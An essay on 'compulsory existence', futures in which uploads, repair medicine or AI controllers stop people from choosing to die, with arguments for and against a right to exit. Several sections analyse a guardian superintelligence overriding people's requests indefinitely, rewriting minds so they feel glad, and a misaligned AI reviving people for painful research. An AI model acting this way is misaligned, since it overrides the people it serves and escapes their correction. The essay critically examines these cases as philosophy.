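# Compulsory existence: futures in which people cannot choose to die

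## How people could lose the ability to die

Compulsory existence is a state in which a person continues to exist, or is brought back, regardless of their wishes, because someone else controls whether they exist. Nobody lives in that state today, but it could become possible with far better medicine, minds run on computers and very capable artificial intelligence. Several of the technologies that people hope will save lives would also move the decision about when a life ends from the person living it to whoever runs the technology.

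Existence is compulsory only if three conditions hold together. It must be technically possible for the person to continue existing. The person must want to stop existing, or be someone who would want to if nobody had tampered with their wishes. And someone else must control whether they continue. A nine-hundred-year-old woman who cannot die but is glad to be alive does not meet the second condition, though her existence would become compulsory if she changed her mind. A patient who depends on a treatment but is free to stop it does not meet the third.

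Exit means a person permanently ending their own existence by choice, including every copy of them that someone could restart. The controller is whoever decides whether that person continues to exist: a state, a company, another person or an AI.

The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person lacks the capacity to end it. He thinks some people are in trap situations now, such as late-stage Alzheimer's patients with untreatable depression and prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death. Trap situations are closely related to compulsory existence, but they depend on whether the life is worth living rather than on what the person wants, and they need no controller, since illness alone can trap someone. If a controller permanently stopped someone who wanted to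 die from ending a life that was still worth living, or would be again, that would be compulsory existence but not a trap situation. In both of Story's present-day examples, the disease or the captors eventually kill the person, but future technology could prevent those deaths.

"For ever" here means "for a very long time", because bodies and computers need energy and, as far as physicists know, the supply within anyone's reach is finite. But a computer could run a simulated mind faster than real time, so even a limited period could be far longer for that mind. In one story, a virtual world simulates its residents' minds at 10,000 times normal speed. Its owner keeps it running for fifty years, during which a resident who finds it unbearably tedious lives through 500,000 years.

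### The five means

People could lose the ability to die through medicine that can repair any damage to a body, including the damage of ageing. The more ambitious proposals involve machines that work at the scale of molecules, and Story notes that scientists dispute whether the laws of nature allow them. Whoever supplied the treatment, such as a health service or a manufacturer, would have control over it, and how much would depend on its design. If the repairs come in courses, a person can decline the next one and will age and die as people do now, so a controller who wants to prevent that has to use force. If the repair system stays in the body permanently and maintains itself, declining treatment has no effect, and the person would have to ask somebody to remove the system.

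An AI system that watched a person at every moment could, in principle, foresee and interrupt any attempt to die, so its operator would control whether the person could choose death. Monitoring alone does not lengthen life, so the person would still die of illness or old age. It could keep someone alive indefinitely only if combined with medicine that could repair any damage to the body, including from aging. The person could then still complain, petition, go to court if there were one, or try to change the operator's mind.

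An upload is a mind run on a computer after someone has scanned and modelled its brain. A backup is a saved state of an upload, and restoration means starting the person again from that state. If somebody holds a backup, the person could be restored after the running version is stopped, so exit has to cover every copy. Whoever owns the storage and the computers controls the copies. A considerate operator might give each upload a command that deletes it everywhere, but the upload could not easily verify from the inside that the command had reached every copy, especially any on servers it did not know about. A controller could also restore the person from a state saved before they decided to leave, and the restored version would not remember the decision.

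*Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, by Turchin and Chernyakov, lists every proposal for bringing back someone who has died that they consider compatible with current science. Much of the list relies on the concept of information-theoretic death, which holds that a person is finally dead only when the information that made them who they were cannot be recovered. Brain preservation is meant to prevent that loss by keeping the brain after legal death, using cold (cryonics) or chemicals. Future technology might repair the preserved brain, or might only read it and use the information to build an upload. Turchin and Chernyakov also describe a method in which an AI reconstructs a person without the brain, using records they left behind.

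The decision to revive someone is made after they die, so they can only try to prevent it beforehand. Refusing preservation is fairly effective against revival from a brain, because an unpreserved brain decays, but it does little to prevent reconstruction from records. Friends and companies hold a lifetime of a person's messages, photographs and recordings, and some companies already make chatbots that imitate the dead. It is doubtful how much of a person such records contain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. Turchin and Chernyakov are more hopeful because they expect a powerful AI with enormous computing power to do most of the reviving.

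Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics in the 1960s, told his readers that anyone who was revived and disliked the future could end their life or be frozen again. Later advocates have given similar assurances. Story points out that these assurances assume a freedom that a revived person might not have. This is part of his objection to the common argument that people who try cryonics have nothing to lose.

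Altering desires differs from the other routes because it removes the wish to die and leaves the person apparently content. The controller would be anyone able to rewrite the brain or the upload. The person would have no reason to resist afterwards, so any objection has to come before the change. This is why the definition of compulsory existence includes what a person *would* want. Otherwise, it would not cover a controller who edited the person's desires thoroughly enough. An upload would be easier to alter than a brain, since its whole mind is data on somebody's machine. Doctors can already act on living brains with magnetic stimulation or implanted electrodes, but they are far from able to remove one specific wish. Zanichelli and colleagues note that these methods affect large populations of neurons and cannot single out cells.

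### Who the controller might be

The consequences of this machinery would depend on who controlled it. A protective state would forbid suicide out of concern for its citizens. Story suggests in a footnote that a virtual world might prohibit suicide for generally sound reasons, but that the ban might still harm people revived from an earlier age, who would probably be very unlike the average resident. Under a state with working courts and elections, those people could at least challenge the ban.

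A company might instead have a financial motive to stop people from ending their existence, like the owner of Story's tedious virtual world, whose residents are profitable. A regulator could overrule such a company if it had jurisdiction and chose to act. If the company went bankrupt, the residents' fate might depend on who bought the servers.

A guardian AI is a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that aims to do what is good for people and has the power to prevent their deaths. Its reasons would resemble the protective state's, but there might be no higher authority to appeal to. A person who wanted to die could only try to convince the AI that dying would be good for them, and it would very likely have considered their argument already.

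A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or users intended, but it need not hate anyone. Story describes intelligent beings, perhaps future humans or a superintelligent AI, who revive people, keep them alive and subject them to agonising research because those people are a rare source of knowledge about the past. A hostile AI would aim to cause suffering for its own sake. Neither kind of AI would give any weight to a plea based on the person's own interests, and this distinguishes them from the guardian AI more than any difference in power does.

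A real arrangement might well combine these types. A government could require a company to keep its residents alive, and the company could leave the enforcement to an AI system. A resident might then struggle to find anyone who admitted to making the decision.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

No one has uploaded a human being or revived a preserved one. Brain maps show most clearly how much work remains. To copy a brain, researchers would need at least a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. The figures below are for the largest maps at that level of detail, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

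| Species | Neurons in the brain | Largest synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | the whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain |

The human sample is roughly one part in 1.4 million of a whole brain. It contains some 16,000 cells, of which human experts had fully checked 104 when the researchers released it. Its images fill 1.4 petabytes, and images of a whole human brain at a comparable resolution would need over a million times as much storage. A model also needs more than wiring. The usual imaging method captures little about the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts, and no team has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

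Headlines about simulations of the whole human brain can mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. An upload would presumably have to be an emulation. One group has run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, at best 65 times slower than real time. Its connections came from brain scans made up of cubes three millimetres on a side, each with 27 times the volume of the largest human wiring map. A network built this way does not contain anyone's memories. A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons, the number in the human cortex. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports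 that Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex does not consider a simulation to be one of the brain just because it matches the brain's size.

Models of animals include more biology. The Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced a model of the fruit fly's brain, built on the real wiring map, that makes a virtual body walk and feed. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the company's co-founder called this a whole-brain emulation. Others in the field seem to use a stricter standard. Two months later, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still put a full emulation of a fly or a larval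 zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human one "a few decades" away.

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives much the same forecast in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*: likely within the next few decades, but not in the next few years. These estimates are not independent, since an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote Schons's report, and people who work on a technology also tend to believe in it. The estimates can also change quickly. A 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, partly because of AI that traces neurons. In September 2026, IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* described a working copy of a single person's brain as something for which the technology still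 had to "catch up".

Research on brain preservation has made progress towards one of its goals, tissue that works again after warming. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), German, Akdas and colleagues cooled the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, from adult mice into a glass-like state without ice, both in slices and with the whole brain in place. After thawing, the tissue spontaneously produced electrical signals again, according to the university's own account, FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026). The recovery was short-term, and no animal woke up. In BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German calls the study a proof of principle and "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". An intact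 brain is harder to preserve than a slice, because protective chemicals have to pass from the blood vessels into the tissue and uneven warming can crack it.

The other goal is to preserve the brain's structure for some later technology to read, without expecting the tissue itself to live again. A 2026 preprint on pig brains reported well-preserved synapses and neural branches that could be traced in three dimensions. The researchers did not recover any brain activity, consciousness or memory (Future Timeline, 2026). Evidence from humans is thinner. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of another 2026 preprint, the human data in that preprint came from one donor, whose brain had been seriously damaged by lack of blood flow before preservation began. Even if this kind of preservation worked perfectly, someone would still have to map the brain and run it as an emulation.

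People are committing themselves to preservation anyway. Story counts hundreds already cryopreserved and thousands more who intend to be. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that Nectome, the company behind the pig experiments, is preparing to offer its process to terminally ill people. Turchin and Chernyakov, who would like to see the dead return, say that no method of reviving them is currently possible. The organisations caring for the preserved mean them well, but Story worries about who will look after them if that changes.

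## The view that everyone keeps a right to end their own existence

People who hold this view think that no controller, however kind, may keep a person in existence once that person has made a settled decision to end their life. Philosophers, a prominent psychiatrist and several advocates of much longer lives have defended versions of it. Most were writing about illness, religion or psychiatric hospitals rather than uploads, but their reasons do not depend on how long a life could last.

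The arguments for this view do not all support the same right. Some writers argue that a person's life is theirs to end, others that the state should not decide how long anyone lives. A more practical argument is that people who can choose to die are harder to mistreat.

### Authority over one's own life

In *Of Suicide*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argues against the belief that only God may decide when a life ends. He reasons that if suicide is wrong, it must breach a duty to God, to other people or to oneself. On the duty to God, he replies that everything people do alters the course of nature. If shortening a life usurps God's role, then so does lengthening one, and a man who turns aside a stone falling towards his head is as guilty as a man who chooses to die. This reply is even stronger against a controller who has kept a person alive for nine centuries, because the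 controller has also interfered with nature.

On duties to others, Hume says a man who withdraws from life "only ceases to do good". He thinks obligations to society are reciprocal, so they lapse when a person stops receiving its benefits, and that nobody has to suffer greatly to do the public a small favour. On duty to oneself, he thinks age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation.

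Hume, in a footnote, quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who gave thanks that nobody can be forced to stay alive. Both men took this as a fact. Compulsory existence would make it false, and people would have to ask others to respect a choice they had always been able to make themselves.

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) distinguishes mandatory rights from discretionary ones. A child's right to education is mandatory because the child also has a duty to attend school. The right to travel is discretionary, since a person who may go to Boston may also stay at home. A mandatory right to life would amount to a duty to stay alive. If the right is discretionary, the right to die is "simply the other side of the coin", and other people may step in only to find out whether the choice is truly voluntary. Feinberg defends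 the discretionary reading, and thinks it is very likely what Thomas Jefferson and the other American founders meant by calling the right inalienable. A person can use the right to live or to die but cannot sign it away, much as Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. A guardian AI that prevented every chosen death would treat life as a mandatory right.

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), Feinberg compares a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, though less seriously than a squadron of jets over its capital. In the same way, nobody may overrule a person's choices about their own life just for that person's good. The life "belongs to him and to no one else", a phrase Feinberg used again in his book *Harm to Self*. He also describes a compromise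 in which autonomy and well-being both count and neither automatically wins. Under this compromise, unlike the sovereignty view, a guardian AI could refuse a request to die whenever it judged that enough happiness lay ahead, and it might nearly always judge this of someone who could live for thousands of years.

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz calls dying voluntarily "our ultimate, fatal freedom" in *Suicide as a Moral Issue* (1999), published by FEE, an American free-market foundation. He denies that wanting to die is a disease and thinks it can never justify taking away someone's liberty. In FEE's *Self-Ownership or Suicide Prevention?* (2004), he compares forcible prevention to detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed, except that suicide is not a crime. He also claims that no evidence shows suicide prevention works. He points out that psychiatrists have a high suicide rate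 and that courts regularly hold hospitals liable for patients' deaths, but neither fact is evidence of whether people who receive help are more likely to survive.

The argument from authority works only if the person is competent and the decision is settled. A suicidal crisis can overwhelm someone and then pass, and stopping them during it may protect their ability to decide rather than override it. Feinberg allows for this, since his position, as Richard Arneson summarises it in *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* (2005), protects only a "sufficiently voluntary choice". Szasz leaves much less room for it, and Feinberg's version seems better.

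But under Feinberg's version, a controller who never wants to let anyone die could keep extending the assessment, or count the wish to die as proof of incompetence. Szasz complained that people already reason this way, believing that "no one in his right mind kills himself". A test of voluntariness is fair only if some people could pass it and it ends within a reasonable time. A year is a tiny part of a life of thousands of years, so a longer delay might count as reasonable in such a life, but a year would be no shorter for someone in severe pain.

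In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that recognising a right to die would harm many patients, even if none of them ever chose death when they would be better off living. Once patients have the option, they may feel that they must justify staying alive to their carers. This could be a serious problem in a virtual world where each resident costs money to run. But withholding the option from a patient who will die anyway is much less drastic than withholding it from someone who cannot otherwise die.

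### Neutrality about lifespan

*Short Essays on Life and Death*, an undated online collection, argues that a state can let people decide how long to live without favouring any answer, just as it can protect speech without agreeing with it. The collection calls this principle amortality, by analogy with "amoral". It covers people who want to die, people who want to live to a certain age and people who would rather live with no end in mind. A standard lifespan would be arbitrary, because it would only reflect what medicine could achieve at the time. The collection's ideal is a society in which nobody dies unwillingly or is forced to be an "obligate immortal".

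One advantage of neutrality over the argument from authority is that it does not require anyone to approve of suicide. Someone who thinks suicide is always wrong could accept neutrality, just as a religious person can defend other people's right to worship differently. The comparison with belief is imperfect, however, because a person can return to a religion they have left but cannot reverse their death. Even a neutral state would therefore have reason to treat a decision to die more cautiously than a decision to carry on. After considering people who are impulsive or have dementia, the essays accept that a society might limit the freedom to die for humanitarian reasons.

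Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body, often appeal to morphological freedom. In *Morphological Freedom*, Anders Sandberg defines this as an extension of the right to one's own body that includes modifying it as one wishes. He starts from the right to life, meaning that others may not prevent a person from surviving. A right to modify one's body does not immediately imply a right to stop surviving, since modifying something usually leaves it in existence. But someone who could change their body however they liked could presumably make it age again, and would then die in time.

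Some transhumanist statements are less neutral about the right to die than they look. The Transhumanist Bill of Rights, which the campaigner Zoltan Istvan took to the US Capitol, upholds morphological freedom and a right to end involuntary suffering. But the text reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Zoltan Istvan* also forbids cultural, ethnic or religious influences on policy from impeding the "possible maximum amount of life hours citizens possess". An official could use that clause to oppose a law that let people choose to die.

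Neutrality also leaves open what people owe to those who depend on them. Hume's remark about merely ceasing to do good is hard to accept when the person is a parent of young children. Feinberg thinks most people normally have a duty not to end their lives because others rely on them, just as owners may not destroy their property if that would seriously harm someone else. In a very long life this duty would often be temporary, because children grow up and people can hand over their responsibilities, so it justifies a delay more easily than a ban. Grief is harder to deal with because, if the mourners also live indefinitely, a rule that nobody may die while someone would miss them could amount to compulsory existence.

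### Exit as a check on power

In *A Custom of the Isle of Cea*, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne retells a story from Philip of Macedon's invasion of the Peloponnese. Someone warned Damidas that the Spartans would suffer if they did not win Philip's favour, and he asked what people who do not fear death could suffer. Damidas was relying on death to limit what Philip could do to them. A ruler who could prevent death would not face that limit and could make even people who do not fear death suffer much more.

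The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave, and that if enough of them leave, its managers have a reason to improve. The owner of a virtual world would likewise lose income if residents left, and might try to find out why. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would similarly let cultural and religious groups live by their own rules, even harsh ones, so long as members are free to leave.

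This check fails if the controller does not need its subjects. Hirschman described how the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries, because the managers could fall back on public money and the customers who left were the ones most likely to have complained. A misaligned AI with no use for its subjects would have even less reason to care whether they stayed. A company that depended on its residents for income would care, but it would also have a strong motive to stop them from leaving, so the check would work only if someone else made sure they could leave. A controller that found certain residents expensive might make their lives worse to get them to leave.

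Ending one's existence also differs from leaving a group because a person who leaves a group normally has somewhere else to go. Most people would put up with a great deal before choosing to die, so a controller could treat them badly for a long time without losing many. A right to move to another host would put more pressure on controllers, and people who used it would lose far less. The argument from power therefore supports a right to move above all, and a right to die mainly for people who have nowhere to move to.

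### Liberty, help and non-restart

Someone who claims a right to end their existence may mean that nobody should stop them, that somebody should help them, or that nobody should restart them afterwards. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

A right to end one's own existence can be weak. Feinberg points out that being at liberty to do something, in the barest sense, means only that a person has no duty to refrain. Others may still be free to interfere unless a further claim gives them a duty not to. Peters (2021), in *Euthanasia and Consensual Harm*, notes that suicide is legal in almost every country. But Szasz observes that if it were legal in the full sense, using force to prevent it would be illegal.

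Getting help to die is a separate matter, and Peters adds that only a minority of places permit euthanasia. Feinberg thinks a person's authority over their body includes a right to have a willing surgeon operate, but does not oblige any particular surgeon to do so. Szasz thinks suicide cannot be a medical treatment, and wants the medical profession neither to prevent it nor to provide it.

This separation makes sense for a person who can act alone, but an upload can do only what the software allows. If the operator provides no way to stop, leaving the person alone keeps them running. Deletion is not a favour from an operator who has put someone in that position, just as unlocking a cell is not a favour from the jailer. An upload's claim not to be kept running therefore requires some help from the operator, though not from bystanders.

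Suppose an operator lets a resident stop on Monday, then restores a backup on Tuesday. Nobody prevented the resident from stopping, yet they exist again and may have to repeat the request. If the operator does this every time, the freedom to stop is useless. A digital person therefore needs the claim against being restarted as well as the claim against being prevented from stopping. The claim against restarting applies to everyone who holds a copy, and mostly requires only that they not run it.

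Backups also create a choice that Feinberg thought impossible. He noted that a person can give away their money and later earn more, but cannot destroy their life for a while and then take it back. An upload could do something close to this by asking to be stopped for a century and then restarted. Operators would need to tell that request from a request to stop for good.

### What supporters of indefinite life accept

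Several people who want indefinite life to be possible also accept a right to end it, and some cite that right in response to the fear that endless life would become unbearable. Ettinger's assurance to people who might dislike the future was an early example. In a post on the blogging site The Orbit, Zinnia Jones writes that "Nobody should be forced to live forever" and that nobody should have to die. Anyone who gives such an assurance has a reason to oppose compulsory existence.

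Mike Perry (2013), in *Deconstructing Deathism*, accepts the right "if reluctantly". He is replying to George Hart's argument that an immortal person must eventually want to die, because anything that remains possible will happen given infinite time. Perry answers that the probability could keep falling as people learned to deal with their problems. He illustrates the mathematics with invented numbers, which he means to be reassuring. If the chance of a serious suicidal spell starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the chance of ever having one is 77% rather than 100%. If it halves every 30 years, the chance is 35%. But even in the more hopeful case, about a third of people would have such a spell. Many might recover with help, but some might still want to die after careful reflection.

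Perry also expects people to protect themselves from destruction by storing backup information, which would make a complete exit harder. He suggests that a person might survive as a duplicate in another universe. If that counts as survival, nobody could guarantee a complete exit, and a controller could promise only that it would never restart the copies within its reach.

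## The view that a benevolent superintelligence should not let people die

Someone could agree that a person's life belongs to that person and still want a guardian AI to refuse requests to die. They need not think suicide is a sin or that wanting to die is an illness. They might simply think that the AI would usually know better than the person what lay ahead, and that it could never put right a mistaken death. The argument goes like this:

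1. Death takes away whatever good the person's future would have contained.
2. A guardian AI could cure the pain, illness and isolation behind most wishes to die, so that future would usually be good.
3. If the AI wrongly lets someone die, nobody can correct the mistake. If it wrongly refuses, it can still agree later.
4. So the AI should refuse, at least for now.

### Why refusing looks safer

The deprivation account holds that death harms people by taking away future good. Its best-known modern defence is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970). The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus had argued that death cannot harm anyone, because once it comes there is nobody left to harm. Nagel replied that a person can suffer a misfortune without feeling it. He imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him like a contented baby. The man does not mind his condition, but he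 has lost the life he would otherwise have had.

On this account, how bad a death is depends on what the person would have had instead. A ninety-year-old who dies of heart failure may lose a year or two. Under a guardian AI, the same person might lose thousands of good years, so better medicine makes each death a greater loss. The account also implies that death is no loss to someone whose future would not have been worth living. Nagel thought such futures were less common than people might suppose. On his view, experience is valuable in itself and can make a life worth living even when the bad things outnumber the good.

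People are free to do many things that are bad for them, so the fact that death would be bad for someone does not by itself permit a superintelligence to prevent it. Supporters of intervention also have to argue that the loss is large enough to justify force.

Defenders of this view can reply that force would seldom be necessary. Many people want to die because of pain, depression, poverty or loneliness, and suicidal crises often pass even with the help available today. A guardian AI could offer far better help, and most people might then withdraw their requests to die. Nobody has built such an AI, so this is speculation, but it is reasonable because the AI is by definition both capable and kind.

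Some people would probably still want to die. A woman in perfect health with plenty of friends might have done everything she hoped to do, or miss a husband who died before anyone could save him, or believe that a human life ought to end. The argument is mainly about people like her, whose reasons for wanting to die the AI could not cure as it could cure an illness.

The claim that a mistaken refusal can be undone is only partly true. If the AI refuses on Monday and agrees on Friday, the woman gets her choice back, but she has still lived through the week. If she spent it in agony, nobody can reverse that harm. The comparison still favours refusing when the delay is short, because a mistaken death could deprive her of thousands of years of life, far more than the week she spends waiting. The case for refusing weakens as the delay grows.

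### How "for now" becomes "for ever"

Suppose that, as a precaution, the AI refuses to let someone die as long as there is at least a 1% chance that they will later be glad it refused. For someone with ten years left to live, the AI would agree once the chance of finding a successful treatment was below about 0.1% a year. For someone with 10,000 years left, it would agree only if the chance was below about one in a million a year. Two people could have the same condition and the same reasons for wanting to die, and the AI would refuse one of them only because she had longer left to live.

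Failed treatments should lower the AI's estimate of how likely a person's despair is to be treatable. Suppose the AI starts out 90% sure that a man's despair is treatable, and its treatment has a 10% chance each year of helping him if it is. If he has not improved after 65 years, the probability that his despair is treatable falls below 1%, and the AI lets him die.

A superintelligence, however, would keep inventing new treatments rather than spend 65 years on one, and an old treatment's failure may be only weak evidence against a new one that works differently. If there is always another treatment to try, and the AI always gives it at least a 1% chance, the estimate never falls below the threshold. The AI could refuse the man every year for a million years, sincerely telling him each time that the refusal was temporary.

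The rule also gives the AI no way to discover that it was wrong to refuse. If the man becomes glad, the refusal counts as right, and if he doesn't, the AI can always assume that he will be glad later. This problem would arise even if the AI's goals were exactly what its makers intended, so it differs from the problem of a badly specified goal of preventing deaths.

Dropping the threshold and weighing costs against benefits could make things worse. Suppose one more year of waiting brings a 1% chance of a cure, which would give the person 10,000 good years. The expected gain is 100 good years, so the AI would refuse to let the person die unless that year was as bad as 100 good years are good. With a million good years at stake, the year would have to be as bad as 10,000 good years are good. The longer people could live, the more suffering the AI would accept on their behalf. Philosophers call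 this kind of reasoning fanaticism, because a small chance of an enormous good outweighs everything else.

### Ways to limit the delay

The simplest remedy is a fixed waiting period. The AI could refuse for ten years, offer every treatment it had during that time, and then agree if the person still wanted to die, whatever it thought of their prospects. The length would be arbitrary, and the AI might have to let someone die a month before a cure was ready. The rule could allow one extension for a particular treatment with a definite date. It would also need to define what counts as a change of mind, because the wait might never end if a brief improvement in mood were enough to restart it.

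Another remedy is to make refusal harder to justify as time passes. The threshold could start at 1% and double every ten years. After 57 years the AI could refuse only if it thought the person was more likely than not to end up glad. After 67 years the threshold would be above 100%, so no prediction could justify refusing.

A guardian that cared only about well-being would object that past suffering is over either way, and that a good future is worth as much after 67 years of waiting as after one. It might accept that its failed predictions were a reason to trust itself less, but that would justify only part of the increase. The rest depends on there being a limit to what anyone may make a person endure for that person's own good. Someone who gives no weight to people's authority over their own lives has no reason to accept such a limit.

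The most direct objection is that the 1% rule ignores what people endure while they wait. Suppose a hundred people want to die, and each has a 1% chance of later being glad that the AI refused. On average, one of them will be glad, and the AI will have kept the other ninety-nine in existence against their will for nothing. Refusing might still be reasonable if the wait were short and comfortable, but it would be very hard to defend if they were suffering and the wait had no end.

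The AI could avoid most of this harm by keeping people unconscious while it looked for a treatment. It could wake them when it had a new treatment to try and let them go back to sleep if the treatment failed. A person might then experience only a few months of waiting in a million years. This would be much kinder than keeping them awake, and an AI that refused to let people die should at least offer it. But it would not give a permanent end to someone who wanted one, and they would have to trust whoever controlled the machinery while they slept.

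### The dispute over hell

Philosophers of religion have already argued at length about whether a loving and enormously powerful God should keep people in hell in existence against their will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell*, the traditional Christian view is that the damned suffer consciously forever. Annihilationists think that the damned eventually cease to exist. They can appeal to the doctrine that everything depends on God for its existence from moment to moment. If that is true, God actively keeps the damned in existence, much as an operator keeps an upload running, rather than merely declining to destroy them.

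The inscription over the gate of hell in Dante's *Inferno* names love as one of the things that built it. In *Dante's Hell, Aquinas's Moral Theory, and the Love of God*, Eleonore Stump (1986) tries to explain this using the ideas of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas thought that being and goodness go together, so destroying something removes some good from the world. He ranked living things above lifeless ones, so he would have counted killing a dog as a loss of being, not just a change from one kind of thing into another.

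If being is always better than non-being, a loving God has a reason to keep even the damned in existence. In her 1995 book review *Kvanvig, THE PROBLEM OF HELL*, Frances Howard-Snyder writes that, on this view, God may overrule a person who would choose not to exist. Stump sees hell as a kind of quarantine that separates sinners from the blessed. Church Life Journal's *The God of Love* also rejects the idea that hell is a torture chamber, and describes Dante's damned as much like the people they were on earth.

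Aquinas's premise is much stronger than Nagel's. A guardian that accepted it would not need to hope for a cure, because it would have a reason to refuse to let a person die even if it was certain that the person would never be glad. The premise also implies that no life could be worse than none, so Story's trap situations could not exist. This implication is hard to believe. Howard-Snyder thinks that some people on earth have lives so bad that it would have been better for them never to have existed.

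In *The Problem of Hell*, Jonathan Kvanvig takes the opposite view from Stump. He thinks anyone who completely rejects God is in effect choosing not to exist, because God is everywhere and sustains everything. A God who loves people will respect that choice, but only when it is final, rational and settled. Until then the person remains in hell, angry and confused. Howard-Snyder notes that someone who never reaches a final decision stays there for ever.

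So Kvanvig also allows a wait that might never end, but a person can end it by making up their mind. Under the 1% rule, the AI waits to see how the person will feel later, so no decision they make now can end the wait.

Kvanvig compares God to a father whose daughter wants to end her life. The father should almost always stop her, because he cannot be sure why she wants to die, whether her decision is rational or whether she would later change her mind. God knows these things, so he does not have this reason to stop her. A guardian AI would know more than the father but less than God. It would be right to hesitate while its predictions were poor, but if it became able to tell that someone would never change their mind, it would lose its best reason for delay.

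Most people think life imprisonment is a milder punishment than execution, which might suggest that existing in hell is better than not existing. Kvanvig answers that modern prisoners have food, company and books. Death might well be attractive to someone locked for life in a dark cell too small to move in. The comparison with prison therefore supports keeping people alive only if their lives have something good in them, which a guardian AI could usually arrange but not guarantee.

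Howard-Snyder doubts that love requires respecting a person's choice. Parents send a five-year-old to school even if he has a settled wish to stay at home with the television and ice cream. She suggests that adults do not treat each other this way because they have more or less finished developing and are roughly equal in maturity. She thinks society would make thirty-one the age of consent if people changed as much between eighteen and thirty-one as they do between five and eighteen. But on some accounts people in heaven never stop developing, and compared with God every adult is like a small child. God might therefore be justified in bringing people to heaven even if they do not want to go.

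Both reasons would apply to a guardian AI, and they also lead to the same endless delay. If people could keep improving their minds for thousands of years, they would never be fully developed, and the AI could always tell them to wait until they were older. By the same reasoning, it could overrule them about marriage, work and everything else. Anyone who finds a permanent childhood unacceptable should accept that people have the right to decide once they understand a choice well enough, even if they could one day understand it better.

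Howard-Snyder also finds a problem with using later gladness as a test. Kvanvig thinks it matters a great deal whether a suicidal person would eventually agree that others had been right to step in. Howard-Snyder imagines God putting Hitler into the same state of mind, down to the last molecule, that he would have reached by freely choosing to love God. Hitler would then be grateful. A guardian AI with similar power over minds could make anyone glad to have been refused on the same day they asked to die, so it could ensure that everyone passed the test. The test is useful only if the AI is not allowed to produce the gladness directly.

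### Whether to offer the option at all

A guardian AI might withhold the option to die because it predicts that nobody would take it. A discussion published by Biola University, a Christian university, considers a similar possibility about God. People may say they would prefer annihilation to hell, but God may know that none of them would go through with an irreversible choice, and so may not offer annihilation. If the AI's prediction were right, though, it is not clear what anyone would gain by withholding the option. Offering it would let people see that the AI was not trapping them.

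Velleman argues in *Against the Right to Die* that merely having the option to die can harm people, because they can then no longer stay alive by default. Staying alive becomes a choice they have made, just as someone invited to a dinner can no longer be absent without declining.

On a BMJ blog, a researcher of end-of-life autonomy argues that having the option to die is good for people even if they do not want to use it. It seems possible for the option to do both good and harm, and which is greater probably depends on a person's circumstances. Velleman is thinking of patients whose families bear the cost of their care. If a guardian AI provided everything, relatives would have less reason to want anyone to die. His argument is also weaker when a person has already asked to die, since refusing the request cannot undo their having considered it. He thinks that some people are entitled to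 help in dying, though he would not make this a universal right.

### What people would want if they knew more

So far the guardian has had to choose between what a person asks for and its own view of what is good for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligence instead aim at people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition* is box B, the one he would want if he knew the facts. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of humanity strongly agree, which is what "coherent" means here.

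This gives clear answers in some cases. Suppose a man wants to die because he believes his pain is incurable, but the AI knows of a cure. He is in the same position as Fred, and the AI should tell him about the cure rather than help him die. Now suppose a woman knows everything relevant, has thought about it for two hundred years and still wants to die. More knowledge and thought would apparently not change her mind, so her volition and her request are the same.

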